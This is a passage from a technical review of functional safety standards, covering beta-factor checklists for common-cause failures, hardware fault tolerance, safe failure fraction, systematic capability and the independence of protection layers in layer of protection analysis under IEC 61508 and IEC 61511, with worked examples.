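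A plant's own records seldom provide enough evidence for this adjustment. Even with six installations combined, five of the seven equipment groups had fewer than ten common-cause events. If a designer assumed a β of 10% for shutdown valves and ten years passed without a shared failure, Hauge and colleagues would allow a somewhat lower β, but not a β of zero. They propose a Bayesian calculation that combines the design value with operating experience, and note that plants did not make such updates at the time.

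Other industries have less data on common-cause failures. Govardhan Rao reports that railways have no counterpart to the nuclear industry's international database of these failures. She also describes a newer score table for Annex D that includes additional defences, but its values come from failures at nuclear plants, so it is not independent evidence for oil and gas equipment.

### A checklist for each type of equipment

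The SINTEF team wrote its own checklists for adjusting the suggested β. Each question has a weight based on the causes found in the field, and the weights add up to 100%. The engineer multiplies each weight by 3 if the plant has no defence, 1 if the defence is average, 0.5 if it is better than average and 0.1 if it has a documented strong effect.

Hauge and colleagues score an example for shutdown valves. Design questions contribute 0.33, environmental questions 0.13 and operational questions 0.33, for a total of 0.79. The adjusted β is 12% × 0.79, or 9.5%. Unlike in Annex D, each improvement in a rated defence lowers the result. The example plant has no routine for adjusting test intervals based on past failures, and the question about this routine has a weight of 3%. An average routine would reduce the question's multiplier from 3 to 1 and lower β by about 0.7 percentage points.

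β would range from 1.2% if every defence were excellent to 36% if every defence were missing, which covers most of the variation between the installations. The multipliers are still a matter of judgement, and nobody can confirm a β of 9.5% at a plant that sees a shared failure once in several years.

Hauge and colleagues also defend using checklists qualitatively, to find weaknesses and choose defences, regardless of how accurate the resulting beta value is. One checklist question is whether crews check similar valves after one has failed, which could have exposed several of the recorded faults earlier. The argument for this use is convincing when the questions match the causes of failure that occur in practice, but weaker when a designer looks for the easiest way to score points. For example, Annex D gives points for diversity, but Hauge and colleagues point out that technicians may know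 each device less well when a plant has many types.

### The Mälardalen proposal

Govardhan Rao and her colleagues at Mälardalen University and the train manufacturer Alstom want a checklist that engineers can extend as technology changes. They add 33 questions to the original 37, many of them about human factors and programmable controllers. Examples are whether the operator has more than ten years of experience with the system and whether application software developers understand common-cause failures.

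The 70 questions fall into ten groups of defences. A group gives high support if every answer is "yes" or "not applicable", medium support if at least half are, and low support otherwise. High support scores 1, medium 5 and low 10, so the worst possible total is 100. The engineer also sets a maximum β according to the safety culture of the industry: 10% if it is strong, 20% if moderate and 30% if poor. The estimate is then:

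β = (total score / 100) × maximum β

Govardhan Rao and colleagues apply this to three pressure sensors in a fictitious overpressure protection system. One group gives high support, seven give medium and two give low, for a total of 1 + 35 + 20 = 56. With a strong safety culture, β is 5.6%. They answer the questions for only one group, separation, and assume scores for the other nine, so the example illustrates the arithmetic but does not test the method.

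With the new formula, questions can be added without inventing a score for each one, but other parts of the formula now depend on judgement. A poor safety culture would triple the result to 16.8% even if every other answer stayed the same. Separation has 15 questions but counts no more than environmental testing, which has two. A single "no" can move a group from high to medium support, and further missing defences then make no difference until fewer than half are in place. The proposal also drops the separate β for detected failures.

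The proposal includes no comparison with failure records. In her companion paper, Govardhan Rao planned to survey railway engineers and then compare the proposed method with the existing one in trials, including one on the electrodynamic brakes of trains.

### Common causes in the third edition

The third edition of IEC 61508 would require a common-cause analysis but leave the β checklist as guidance. The draft of Part 2 that went to a vote in early 2025, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), adds a normative Annex E on common-cause failure analysis, which anyone claiming conformity must follow. The annex covers the method of analysis, the system's architecture, how shared failures spread and what can initiate them, and it includes a non-exhaustive table of initiators.

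IEC's draft of Part 6 keeps Annex D informative and gives field equipment and logic solvers separate scoring tables. If IEC adopts both parts in this form, designers will still be able to choose how to estimate β, but they will have to analyse the shared causes whichever method they use.

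## Hardware fault tolerance and limits on combining components

A calculated PFD depends on failure rates and beta values, and the Norwegian records suggest handbook betas were less than half of those observed in plants. IEC 61508 and IEC 61511 therefore require minimum redundancy in each part of a safety function, even when the calculation shows a single device would be enough. IEC 61508 also limits how much a designer can claim by combining components, because extra hardware does not remove a design fault that the components share.

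### Why a good PFD is not enough

The Bureau of Indian Standards text gives two reasons for requiring a minimum hardware fault tolerance: designers make many assumptions, and the failure rates of components in a particular process are uncertain. The true rates may be higher or lower than assumed. According to The 61508 Association's *Fault Tolerant Systems* (2023), industrial databases tend to overstate random failure rates because they often include other kinds of failure, and the rates for similar components can vary with the source.

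Suppose a manufacturer's data show that a shutdown valve has 2 × 10⁻⁷ undetected dangerous failures per hour. With yearly tests, its PFD is 8.8 × 10⁻⁴, within the SIL 3 band, so a designer might install only one. If deposits in the plant raise the true rate to 10⁻⁶, the PFD rises to 4.4 × 10⁻³ and the valve reaches only SIL 2. At that higher rate, two such valves with a β of 10% would have a PFD of 4.6 × 10⁻⁴, still within SIL 3.

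The second valve does not make the PFD less sensitive to the error, but its roughly tenfold margin can absorb it.

### Counting tolerated faults

Hardware fault tolerance is the number of dangerous hardware faults a subsystem can have and still perform its safety function. For MooN voting it equals N − M. A single device has a fault tolerance of 0. The tolerance is 1 for 1oo2 and 2oo3 arrangements and 2 for a 1oo3 arrangement. A 2oo2 arrangement also has a tolerance of 0, because both devices must work.

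The minimum fault tolerance applies separately to the sensors, the logic solver and the final elements, so a third sensor cannot make up for a missing valve. Self-tests do not raise the fault tolerance. A transmitter that detects its own fault and shuts down the plant is safer than one that does not, but both have a fault tolerance of 0. *The Advantages of Hardware Fault Tolerance*, a blog post by the chip maker Analog Devices, attributes this rule to clause 7.4.4.1.1 of IEC 61508-2. The standard credits self-tests through a different measure, the safe failure fraction.

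### Safe failure fraction and Route 1H

The safe failure fraction (SFF) is the share of a component's failures that either lead to the safe state or are dangerous but detectable by self-tests:

SFF = (λS + λDD) / (λS + λDD + λDU)

Here λS is the rate of safe failures, λDD the rate of dangerous failures that self-tests detect, and λDU the rate of those they miss. *Systematic Capability for Elements* (Reeve, 2014) gives an example data sheet for a position sensor. Per million hours, the sensor has about 2.8 safe failures, 3.2 detected dangerous failures and 2.1 undetected ones. Its SFF is therefore 6.0 / 8.1, or 74%.

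IEC 61508-2 offers two ways to set the minimum fault tolerance. Route 1H uses the SFF and the type of component. According to PR electronics, an instrument maker, type A components are simple devices with well-defined failure modes, and type B components are complex ones. The *Q2 2024 Issue* (2024) of PTQ, a refining trade magazine, reproduces the Route 1H limits. The table shows the highest SIL a designer may claim at each fault tolerance (FT).

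| SFF | Type A, FT 0 | Type A, FT 1 | Type A, FT 2 | Type B, FT 0 | Type B, FT 1 | Type B, FT 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 60% | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | Not allowed | SIL 1 | SIL 2 |
| 60% to 90% | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 |
| 90% to 99% | SIL 3 | SIL 4 | SIL 4 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 |
| 99% or more | SIL 3 | SIL 4 | SIL 4 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 | SIL 4 |

The position sensor is a type B device with a PFD of 0.0094, just inside the SIL 2 band. Because it has an SFF of 74% and no redundancy, Route 1H limits it to SIL 1. Adding a second sensor in 1oo2 raises the limit to SIL 2, and adding a third in 1oo3 raises it to SIL 3.

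### Route 2H and the price of confidence

Route 2H uses failure data from the field instead of the SFF. For functions that act on demand, it requires a fault tolerance of 0 at SIL 1 and SIL 2, of 1 at SIL 3, and of 2 at SIL 4. SIL 2 functions that act frequently or continuously need a fault tolerance of 1. Type B components must also detect at least 60% of their dangerous failures, a requirement the position sensor only just meets.

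In return, the designer must allow for uncertainty in the data and show with more than 90% confidence that the function meets its target PFD. This can require a lot of operating experience. If a plant has run 20 valves for five years without a dangerous failure, it has 100 valve-years of evidence. The 90% upper bound on the dangerous failure rate is then 2.3 / 100 = 0.023 per year, because valves with that rate would have a 10% chance of showing no failures. With yearly tests, the corresponding PFD is 0.0115, which is too high to support SIL 2 for a single valve. The plant would need about 115 failure-free valve-years to support SIL 2 for the valve alone, and more to leave room for the sensor and logic solver.

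Plants can pool their records to reach such totals, but given the differences between the Norwegian installations, even a precise average may be a poor estimate for a particular plant.

### Objections to the safe failure fraction

A component's SFF rises if it fails safely more often, even if it fails dangerously just as often. If the position sensor had 15.7 safe failures per million hours instead of 2.8, its SFF would rise from 74% to 90%, and Route 1H would allow a single sensor at SIL 2 rather than SIL 1. But the sensor would cause a false trip about every seven years instead of every 41, and its PFD would be no better.

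SFF also gives manufacturers a reason to aim for 60%. In a SIL 3 function, Route 1H requires three type A valves in series if their SFF is below 60%, but only two at 60% or higher. PTQ reports that designers and manufacturers have always tried to prove an SFF of at least 60% to avoid the cost of the third valve.

According to O'Reilly's *The 2010 Version of IEC 61508*, the 2010 edition stressed that failures are "safe" only if they force the safe state, as in a false trip. Failures with no effect on the safety function therefore cannot be used to raise the SFF. The edition also introduced Route 2H, which lets designers avoid using the SFF.

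The narrower definition removes one way of inflating the SFF, but genuine false trips still raise it. Even so, there is a reasonable case for crediting detected failures, because a second device may add little when the first finds most of its dangerous faults within seconds and then shuts down the process. The Analog Devices post opposes mandatory single-fault tolerance. Without some measure of self-testing, a general minimum for fault tolerance would have to treat a device with fast, effective self-tests like one with none. Diagnostic coverage, the share of dangerous failures that are detected, would provide that measure without rewarding false trips. IEC's 2025 draft of the third edition keeps the SFF and both Route 1H tables.

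### From three valves to two in the process industry

The first edition of IEC 61511 had its own minimum fault tolerances. They depended on the safe failure fraction (SFF) only for programmable logic solvers. Sensors, final elements and other logic solvers shared a single series of values. The second edition replaced both sets in 2016.

| Level | 2003: programmable logic solver, SFF below 60% | SFF 60% to 90% | SFF above 90% | 2003: sensors, final elements and other logic solvers | 2016: any subsystem |
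|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SIL 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 on demand, 1 if frequent or continuous |
| SIL 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Designers had to adjust the 2003 hardware fault tolerance values for sensors and final elements. The Bureau of Indian Standards text increases the value by one unless the device mainly fails to the safe state or its dangerous failures are detectable. It allows designers to reduce the value by one if they chose the device on evidence of prior use and users can adjust only process settings, such as the measuring range, that are protected by a password or jumper.

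Shutdown valves mostly fail dangerously, by sticking. At SIL 3, valves with good evidence of prior use therefore needed a fault tolerance of 2 + 1 − 1 = 2, which meant three valves in series. Without that evidence, four were needed. In a 2016 paper summarised in Wolters Kluwer's *Functional Safety* (2017), the functional safety engineer Mirek Generowicz also gives three valves as the minimum unless automatic diagnostics run continuously, which he considers rarely practicable in process plants. He reports that non-compliance was widespread and that most plants used two valves. A third valve costs more and can close when it shouldn't, stopping production.

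The 2003 text let designers use the Route 1H tables of IEC 61508 instead. Derbyshire (2016), in *The long awaited IEC 61511 edition 2*, says designers claimed compliance with whichever standard a function could satisfy, a practice he does not support.

The 2016 edition aligned its minimum with Route 2H and accepts two valves at SIL 3, but designers must justify the failure rates they use and account for uncertainty in them. Wolters Kluwer's article notes that the proposed text did not require 90% confidence but called for an equivalent demonstration. Designers must also record the revision of every device they select based on prior use and reassess the evidence if the device changes.

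Derbyshire supports the change because plant operators have access to field data. However, the valve calculation shows that operators may have too few records, and many crews in the Norwegian study failed to recognise repeated faults. The new rule is safer than the old one only where operators collect better data than before. Where plants had ignored the three-valve rule, though, the change removed little actual redundancy.

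The 2016 edition also dropped the requirement for separate wiring from each field device to the logic solver. Derbyshire expects a negligible effect, because PFD calculations have never included this wiring as a source of failure. Their omission of it is weak reassurance, since a shared cable can disable several sensors.

### A SIL 2 and a SIL 3 function

Suppose the vessel from the first section has pressure transmitters with the same failure rates as Reeve's position sensor. Its shutdown valves are type A devices with 10⁻⁶ undetected dangerous failures per hour, no self-tests and an SFF below 60%. Any one transmitter can trigger the shutdown, and any one valve can stop the flow. The table shows how many of each the rules require, assuming that the transmitters do not need the extra fault tolerance described in the 2003 edition.

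| Rule | SIL 2 transmitters | SIL 2 valves | SIL 3 transmitters | SIL 3 valves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61511 (2003), no reduction for prior use | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| IEC 61511 (2003), with the reduction | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Route 1H | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Route 2H or IEC 61511 (2016) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

A design can meet the minimum hardware fault tolerance and still exceed the PFD limit. At SIL 2, one transmitter and one valve satisfy the minimum in the 2016 edition, but their PFDs of 0.0094 and 0.0044 add up to 0.0138, above the limit of 0.01. Adding a second transmitter, assuming a β of 10%, reduces the total to about 0.0054 and leaves room for the logic solver's PFD.

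The SIL 3 function's two transmitters and two valves have a combined PFD of about 0.0015, which meets only SIL 2. Testing them every six months instead of yearly lowers it to about 0.0007, within the SIL 3 limit of 0.001. The function then has enough fault tolerance and a low enough PFD, provided that the logic solver adds less than 0.0003 and the field data are good enough. It still does not qualify for SIL 3 under IEC 61508, because the transmitter's data sheet lists only level 2 protection against design faults.

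### Systematic capability

That rating is the transmitter's systematic capability (SC), which runs from SC 1 to SC 4. It measures confidence that an element (the standard's term for a component or part of a subsystem) is sufficiently free of systematic faults for the corresponding SIL. The rating covers one specified function and holds only if users follow the device's safety manual.

According to Reeve, a manufacturer can establish the rating by three routes. Route 1S requires prescribed methods of design, checking and testing, Route 2S relies on proven use, and Route 3S applies to existing software. Under Route 1S, project management is mandatory at every level but must be more effective at higher levels. Low effectiveness requires defined responsibilities, scheduling and training, while high effectiveness includes validation by people independent of the designers.

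The rating therefore describes the quality of the development process and the evidence for it. It does not measure the number of remaining faults, so an SC 3 device does not necessarily have a tenth as many as an SC 2 device. The rating also supports the PFD calculation. Schäbe (2025) argues in *Systematic Failures in Functional Safety and the Probability Measure* that reducing systematic failures helps keep probability calculations valid when conditions change.

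Sources disagree about whether IEC 61511 uses the systematic capability rating. Generowicz's preview of the second edition listed requirements for systematic capability among the changes. Kenexis' *Systematic Safety Integrity*, a consultancy's article about the published edition, says that the term appears only as a definition and that the standard favours qualitative judgement. They may describe different versions of the text, since Generowicz wrote before publication.

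The first edition contained checks for design faults in devices chosen on the basis of prior use. For a programmable logic solver in a SIL 2 function, the Bureau of Indian Standards text requires a formal assessment of measures such as program monitoring, fault-insertion tests and trusted software modules. The same list excludes systems that use artificial intelligence or dynamic reconfiguration.

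### Combining two elements

Clause 7.4.3 of IEC 61508-2 lets a designer treat two elements of capability SC N as SC N + 1. Kenexis reproduces much of the clause, and Reeve and Microchip's *Rationale*, a chip maker's design guide, describe its limits. The conditions are as follows:

- A systematic fault in one element must not defeat the safety function unless a second systematic fault occurs in the other. This excludes a sensor and a logic solver in series, because a fault in either would be enough.
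- If the ratings differ, the lower one is the starting point.
- The designer must use a common-cause analysis to show that the elements are sufficiently independent. Interference between them, or between them and their environment, must be unlikely enough for the SIL in question.
- The gain is one level, however many elements the designer combines, and each element can contribute to such a gain only once.

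Without the last condition, a designer could combine two SC 1 elements to reach SC 2, then two of those pairs to reach SC 3. Combining two of those groups of four would allow a claim of SC 4, even though all eight elements came from development processes suitable for no more than SIL 1.

Hardware fault tolerance has no comparable one-level cap. Reeve gives an example of three redundant elements, the best of which meets the hardware rules for SIL 2. The group can tolerate two faults, which adds two levels and gives SIL 4. The elements are rated SC 2, SC 2 and SC 3, so their combined capability is only SC 3 (2 + 1). The lower result applies, so the subsystem is limited to SIL 3. In another of his examples, an SC 1 element and an SC 2 element together give SC 2, which the better element already had.

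Microchip shortens the rule to "SIL1 + SIL1 = SIL2", which is misleading because the rule raises only the systematic capability. The combination must still meet the fault-tolerance minimum and the PFD target for SIL 2.

The car industry's standard, ISO 26262, uses a related method that starts with the requirement for the whole system and divides it between independent elements. Its levels run from A to D, and two level B elements can together satisfy a level D requirement. In ISO 26262, a pair of elements can satisfy a requirement two levels above that of each element, compared with only one level in IEC 61508, though Microchip calls the two methods essentially equivalent. Both methods depend on the claim that the elements are independent.

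### What identical devices share

The two transmitters in the SIL 3 example have a fault tolerance of 1. If they are the same model, they share every design fault, so they do not meet the first condition for combining elements. Kenexis therefore leaves an identical pair at SC N. To reach SIL 3 with that model, the manufacturer would have to justify SC 3 for the device itself, through better development evidence or proven use.

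The 11 shutdown valves of the wrong type in the Norwegian records show why fault tolerance alone is not enough. Two of them in series would have had a fault tolerance of 1 but would still have failed on every loss of power. Fault tolerance covers only hardware faults that appear in one device at a time, and these valves had no such fault.

Replacing one transmitter with a different SC 2 model could bring the pair to SC 3. The clause lists several possible ways to achieve independence:

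- different methods of achieving the same result
- different types of equipment
- no shared parts or services whose failure would disable both elements
- no shared operating, maintenance or test procedures

A note lists these as possible approaches, and the clause sets no numerical threshold for "sufficient" independence. For example, an assessor must judge whether two models from different manufacturers are independent enough if they contain the same sensing chip.

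Even a convincing case for the devices does not cover faults elsewhere in the function. If an engineer specifies the wrong trip point, two completely different transmitters will both act too late. Kenexis also disputes the claim, which it associates with vendors, that diverse devices make systematic failures unlikely. Experiments with separately written programs give some support to that doubt.

Ricque (2013), in *HFT and systematic capability in IEC 61508 and IEC 61511*, criticized the wording of a version of the rule then under consideration for IEC 61511. He read it as a complicated way of requiring that the function fail only if both devices fail. He argued that the rule is ambiguous and sometimes impossible to apply because it defines elements by their function, and he asked whether anyone could turn it into a method for designing compliant systems.

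IEC's draft third edition keeps a clause on combining elements and is meant to clarify the difference between the SIL a function requires and the systematic capability its elements achieve. Its mandatory annex on common-cause analysis would give assessors a more definite basis for judging independence, but they would still have to decide how much independence is enough.

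## Independence rules for protection layers in IEC 61511

An assessor deciding whether two transmitters are independent enough can at least work from a clause on combining elements. More credit depends on the same judgement between whole protection layers, because a plant may multiply the PFDs of three or four layers. IEC 61511 limits the number of layers a plant may credit within its control system and requires an assessment of what the layers share, but it gives no default β. Engineers usually apply these rules through layer of protection analysis (LOPA), a simplified risk calculation that uses round numbers.

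### How the analysis works

Several chemical companies developed LOPA separately in the 1990s. In 2001 the Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), part of the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, published a common version as a textbook. William Bridges and Art Dowell were its principal authors. In *Key Issues After 30 Years of Implementing LOPA*, Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026) say engineers have likely carried out several million LOPAs.

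Each calculation covers one scenario, a single cause that leads to a single consequence. Foord, Gulland and colleagues (2004), in *Applying the Latest Standard for Functional Safety*, describe a procedure with these steps:

1. Take a hazard from an earlier hazard study and describe its consequence, such as an explosion in a compressor building.
2. Rate the severity and set a target frequency.
3. List the causes and estimate how often each occurs.
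4. For each cause, identify the protection layers and their PFDs.
5. Multiply the frequency of each cause by the PFDs of its layers, and add up the results.
6. Divide the target by this total to find the highest acceptable PFD for the SIS function.

In Foord and colleagues' compressor example, the worst case without an SIS is 0.01 events per year and the target is 10⁻⁷, so the SIS function would need a PFD of 10⁻⁵, the most demanding limit of SIL 4. They treat any SIL 3 or SIL 4 result as a reason to check whether the design relies too heavily on the SIS. Such results are rare. On an offshore gas platform that they consider reasonably typical, 281 of 300 functions needed no SIL, 18 needed SIL 1 and one needed SIL 2.

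The outcome depends heavily on step 4, since each tenfold credit for another layer lowers the requirement on the SIS by one level.

### Tests for a protection layer

A safeguard must pass three tests before it earns credit in a LOPA. It must be effective, independent and auditable.

An effective layer detects the problem and stops the scenario in time. An operator's response to an alarm gets no credit if it takes 20 minutes and the vessel can fail in 15. ISA, the International Society of Automation, gives the example of a distillation column whose operators keep the temperature controller in manual about a quarter of the time. Even if the controller works on 90% of demands when it is in automatic, its PFD is 1 − 0.9 × 0.75, or about 0.33. This is too high for a protection layer, which must work on at least 90% of demands.

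An independent layer works regardless of what caused the scenario or whether any other credited layer has failed. The same column has a turbine-driven pump and an electric spare, so a power cut cannot stop both. The logic that starts the spare also runs outside the BPCS, so a BPCS fault does not disable it.

The third test requires records and periodic trials that support the claimed PFD. Ed Marszal, who heads Kenexis and sits on the American committee for the standard, counts seven criteria in current use, including protection against tampering and control of later changes to the layer.

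A layer can fail one of these tests even when a handbook gives it credit. Foord and colleagues allow an alarm a risk reduction factor of up to 10 and report that relief valves usually qualify for 100 or more. But many relief valves have block valves on either side, which crews close for maintenance and may forget to reopen. Bridges and colleagues cite company studies in which relief valves had PFDs of 0.001 to 0.02, while crews had left a block valve closed 1% to 4% of the time, even though it was tagged to stay open. If a relief valve has a PFD of 0.01 and a 2% chance of a closed block valve, the combined PFD is about 0.03, which gives a risk reduction factor of about 33. A 2015 CCPS guideline sets the PFD of such an arrangement at 0.1 until the site proves a low error rate or installs a more reliable way of keeping the path open.

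### Limits on the control system

The BPCS does not have to meet IEC 61511, but many plants program protective actions into it. Clause 9 restricts the credit for those actions. Its numbering changed in the current (2016) edition, so references in older guides often point to the wrong clause.

| Subject | 2003 edition | Edition in force |
|---|---|---|
| BPCS as a protection layer | 9.4.1 | 9.3.1 |
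| Maximum risk reduction factor | 9.4.2 (below 10) | 9.3.2 (10 or less) |
| Maximum number of BPCS layers | No limit | 9.3.4 |
| Independence of those layers | No separate clause | 9.3.5 |
| Common-cause assessment | 9.5 | 9.4 |

Under the 2003 text, anyone who claimed a factor above 10 had to design the BPCS to the standard's requirements. In *Improve Operations and Reduce Process Risk by Automating the Application of Knowledge*, an engineering firm's white paper, Schaffer describes a similar consequence under the current American edition and considers it impractical in most cases.

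Clause 9.3.4 allows a plant to credit at most one BPCS layer in a scenario if a BPCS failure caused the event, and at most two if something else caused it.

Kenexis illustrates the rule with a fired heater, in which burners heat a liquid flowing through tubes. If the flow stops, the tubes can overheat, melt and burst. A shutdown prevents this but forces a long restart, so many operators first let the BPCS turn the burners down to a minimum flame. The BPCS also sounds an alarm when the tube temperature is high. If the BPCS flow controller fails and stops the flow, the plant may credit either the minimum-flame action or the alarm, but not both. Only the alarm is likely to qualify, because the minimum-flame action probably uses the failed controller's sensor. If the cause is a failed pump outside the BPCS, the plant may credit both.

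The standard also limits how reliable a plant may assume its control system to be. Under clause 8.2.2 of the Bureau of Indian Standards text, the assumed dangerous failure rate of a BPCS that causes demands cannot be lower than 10⁻⁵ per hour, or about one failure in 11 years. If one BPCS layer is credited with a tenfold risk reduction, the calculated frequency of an event that starts in the BPCS cannot fall below about one in 114 years without credit for layers outside the BPCS.

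A backup controller does not change these limits. Many control systems have a "hot standby", which takes over when the main controller fails. According to a note to clause 9.3.5, the two controllers are not independent, because they share a backplane, diagnostic software and a switching mechanism. Marszal adds that the standby takes over only after the system detects a fault, so an undetected fault leaves the main controller in charge.

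### One transmitter behind two layers

Suppose the heater's pump fails once in ten years, a frequency of 0.1 per year. The minimum-flame trip and the operator alarm each have a PFD of 0.1, and an SIS function that cuts off the fuel has a PFD of 0.01. These figures are illustrative. If all three layers fail independently, the tubes burst with a frequency of:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 1 × 10⁻⁵ per year

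Now suppose that the alarm responds to low flow rather than tube temperature, and that it reads the same flow transmitter as the trip. The transmitter has a PFD of 0.03, which is already part of the 0.1 for each layer. A fault tree, which traces combinations of component failures, treats the transmitter as a separate event. The other parts of each layer then have a PFD of about 0.07. Both layers fail if the transmitter fails or if the other parts of both fail:

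0.03 + 0.07 × 0.07 ≈ 0.035

0.1 × 0.035 × 0.01 = 3.5 × 10⁻⁵ per year

The transmitter causes 30% of each layer's failures but about 86% of their joint failures. When the trip has failed, the alarm fails 35% of the time, instead of the 10% expected if the layers were independent. The correlation between their failures (phi) is about 0.28.

LOPA cannot represent this partial overlap. Bridges and colleagues say analysts must use a fault tree or an event tree when layers are not independent. An analyst who uses only LOPA has to count the trip and the alarm as one layer, which gives 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 1 × 10⁻⁴ per year.

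| Treatment of trip and alarm | Combined risk reduction factor | Bursts per year | SIS PFD needed for 1 × 10⁻⁵ per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two independent layers | 100 | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.01 |
| Fault tree with the shared transmitter | 29 | 3.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.003 |
| One layer | 10 | 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.001 |

Simple multiplication understates the frequency by a factor of 3.5. This leaves the plant with an SIS function that reduces risk too little to meet its target, and the LOPA worksheet would not show the shortfall. Counting only one layer overstates the frequency by a factor of nearly 3, which adds expense because it pushes the SIS function to the threshold of SIL 3.

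The overlap is worse when the transmitter also causes the event. If the flow controller uses it too, a false high reading can make the controller reduce the flow while preventing both the trip and the alarm from activating. If such a fault occurred once every ten years, the tubes would burst with a frequency of 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 per year, a hundred times the first result.

### One credit or two

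Functions in the same BPCS usually share a logic solver even when they have separate transmitters. The 2001 CCPS textbook offered two ways to treat them. Approach A assumes that any failure in a BPCS loop disables every function in that logic solver. The BPCS therefore gets one credit if something else caused the event and none if the BPCS caused it. Under certain conditions, Approach B allows one more credit in each case. Clause 9.3.4 sets the same maximum as Approach B.

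Approach B relies on the observation that sensors and valves fail much more often than logic solvers. *Applicability of LOPA Summation on Scenarios with Multiple Bpcs Failure* puts the difference at at least two orders of magnitude, so the logic solver still works in 99 out of 100 loop failures.

If the heater's trip and alarm share only a logic solver, and it causes 1% of the failures of each, the logic solver's PFD is 0.001. Both layers then fail on about 0.0108 of demands, which gives a factor of 93, close to the 100 claimed. Adding a third function in the same logic solver would raise the factor to about 510, half of the 1,000 that multiplication gives. Marszal found the same pattern in his own fault trees, where a shared processor allows a factor of 100 but not 1,000. He therefore argues for stopping at two functions.

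If the logic solver caused 10% of the failures instead, the factor for two functions would be only 55. The case for Approach B therefore depends on evidence about the particular system. The Petro Solutions' *Guidelines for Counting Multiple Functions in One BPCS as IPLs*, a summary of the CCPS method, lists the main conditions:

- Each function has its own sensor and final element, which the cause of the event does not involve either.
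- The functions do not share an input or output card unless performance data justify it, since these cards can fail more often than the logic solver.
- The plant restricts access to the program and to alarm bypasses.
- Records of failures, inspections and tests support the claimed reliability.
- At most one of the two functions relies on a person, unless the analyst can fully demonstrate that two human actions are independent.

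Experts disagree about whether layers can share a processor. Marszal accepts a shared processor if everything else is separate. Bridges and colleagues read the current standard as requiring separate processor cards too, with only the backplane in common. The wording that Marszal reads out from clause 9.3.5 requires enough separation to preserve the credit claimed for each layer, and a note lists processors among the items that an assessor can consider. This wording does not settle the disagreement. On the figures above, a shared processor is acceptable when it causes about 1% of failures, but a plant needs data to show that it does.

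Approach A needs no such data, and two analysts using it should reach the same answer. Schaffer reports that it is becoming more common, because not every BPCS can sustain a factor of 100 over its whole life. Approach A also allows for causes that a hardware failure rate leaves out. An engineer who loads a faulty program, or bypasses a group of alarms and forgets to restore them, can disable both functions at once.

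Schaffer argues that the strict approach shifts risk reduction from the BPCS to the SIS, which shuts the plant down abruptly. Restarts are riskier than normal operation, and each shutdown puts extra stress on hot, pressurised equipment. Managers also find it harder to justify BPCS improvements that earn no credit in the risk analysis. These are reasons to build good BPCS protection whether or not it earns credit, but they do not show that two functions are independent.

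Operator alarms complicate both approaches. Operators usually see an alarm on a BPCS screen and often respond through the same screen. Some companies count the alarm within the BPCS limit, while others treat it as separate. The standard's diagram of typical layers shows process alarms in two places. For Marszal, any alarm that runs through the BPCS counts towards the limit of two. Schaffer expects a forthcoming American standard, ISA 84.91.03, to adopt this view more formally.

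### Devices shared between control and safety

Clause 11 sets separate rules for devices shared by the BPCS and the SIS. According to the Bureau of Indian Standards text, a BPCS that does not meet the standard must be separate enough from the SIS that it cannot compromise the safety functions. A note allows the BPCS to use an SIS device if a BPCS failure would not affect those functions.

The hardest case is a device whose failure both starts the event and disables the protection. Kenexis gives the example of a single flow transmitter used both to control the flow through a heater and to trigger the fuel shutdown. If its connections freeze, the reading can stay normal while the real flow falls. In the worked case, the tubes would burst every time this happened, because the SIS function, the trip and the alarm would all fail together. Kenexis considers such sharing a violation that plants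 cannot "assess away" without rigorous mathematical proof, which they often cannot obtain.

Gandy, of the certification company exida, describes the standard as more permissive because it allows shared devices within constraints, but his advice is similar. In his experience, the shared device is most often a valve, and its failure usually places a demand on the SIS while also weakening it. He requires evidence that the shared valve is suitable for safety use and a common-cause analysis, and he recommends separation wherever possible.

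The 61508 Association's *Integrated and Separate?* (2017) describes designs that separate the BPCS and the SIS to different degrees. The most separate designs give each system its own controllers, networks and engineering computers, often from different suppliers. Others have separate controllers but share a network or an engineering computer. The most integrated designs run both systems in the same controller.

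When the two systems come from different suppliers, different teams have probably made different design choices, and the Association takes this as some assurance that common causes of failure are under control. A single supplier has to address these causes deliberately, usually by using different hardware or software in the two systems, and an outside certifier then checks the result. Assurance from using two suppliers is easy to obtain, but nobody has necessarily looked for shared faults. The single-supplier approach includes an explicit analysis, though it covers only the product.

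A product certificate does not cover the people who configure, modify and maintain the system, and these may be the same engineers when one supplier provides both the BPCS and the SIS. The Association recommends separate documents and test procedures, and preferably separate teams. It also notes that plants change the BPCS far more often than the SIS, so a shared engineering computer creates frequent opportunities to alter the SIS by mistake. Closer integration also increases the risk of a cyberattack.

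### Assessing what the layers share

Clause 9.4 applies to all protection layers, including those with no devices in common. Assessors must show that the likelihood of shared failures is "sufficiently low" compared with the integrity that the layers need. They have to consider four matters:

- independence between the layers
- diversity between the layers
- physical separation
- common-cause failures between the layers, and between them and the BPCS

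Physical separation alone may achieve little. Two flow transmitters can have separate connections to the same pipe, and the same solids can plug both. The standard gives a related example in which deposits block both a relief valve and the SIS sensors. This would defeat a mechanical layer and an electronic one together, although they differ in almost every other respect.

The assessment may be qualitative in most cases, and the clause sets no numerical limit. According to Kenexis, many companies carry it out after the LOPA, when a small group of instrument specialists reviews every credited layer. The LOPA often comes before the detailed design. According to the Bureau of Indian Standards text, common causes may not be visible at that stage, and engineers must reconsider the SIL once they have designed the layers. For example, an alarm that looked independent in the LOPA can lose its credit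 if a designer later connects it to the transmitter used by the trip.

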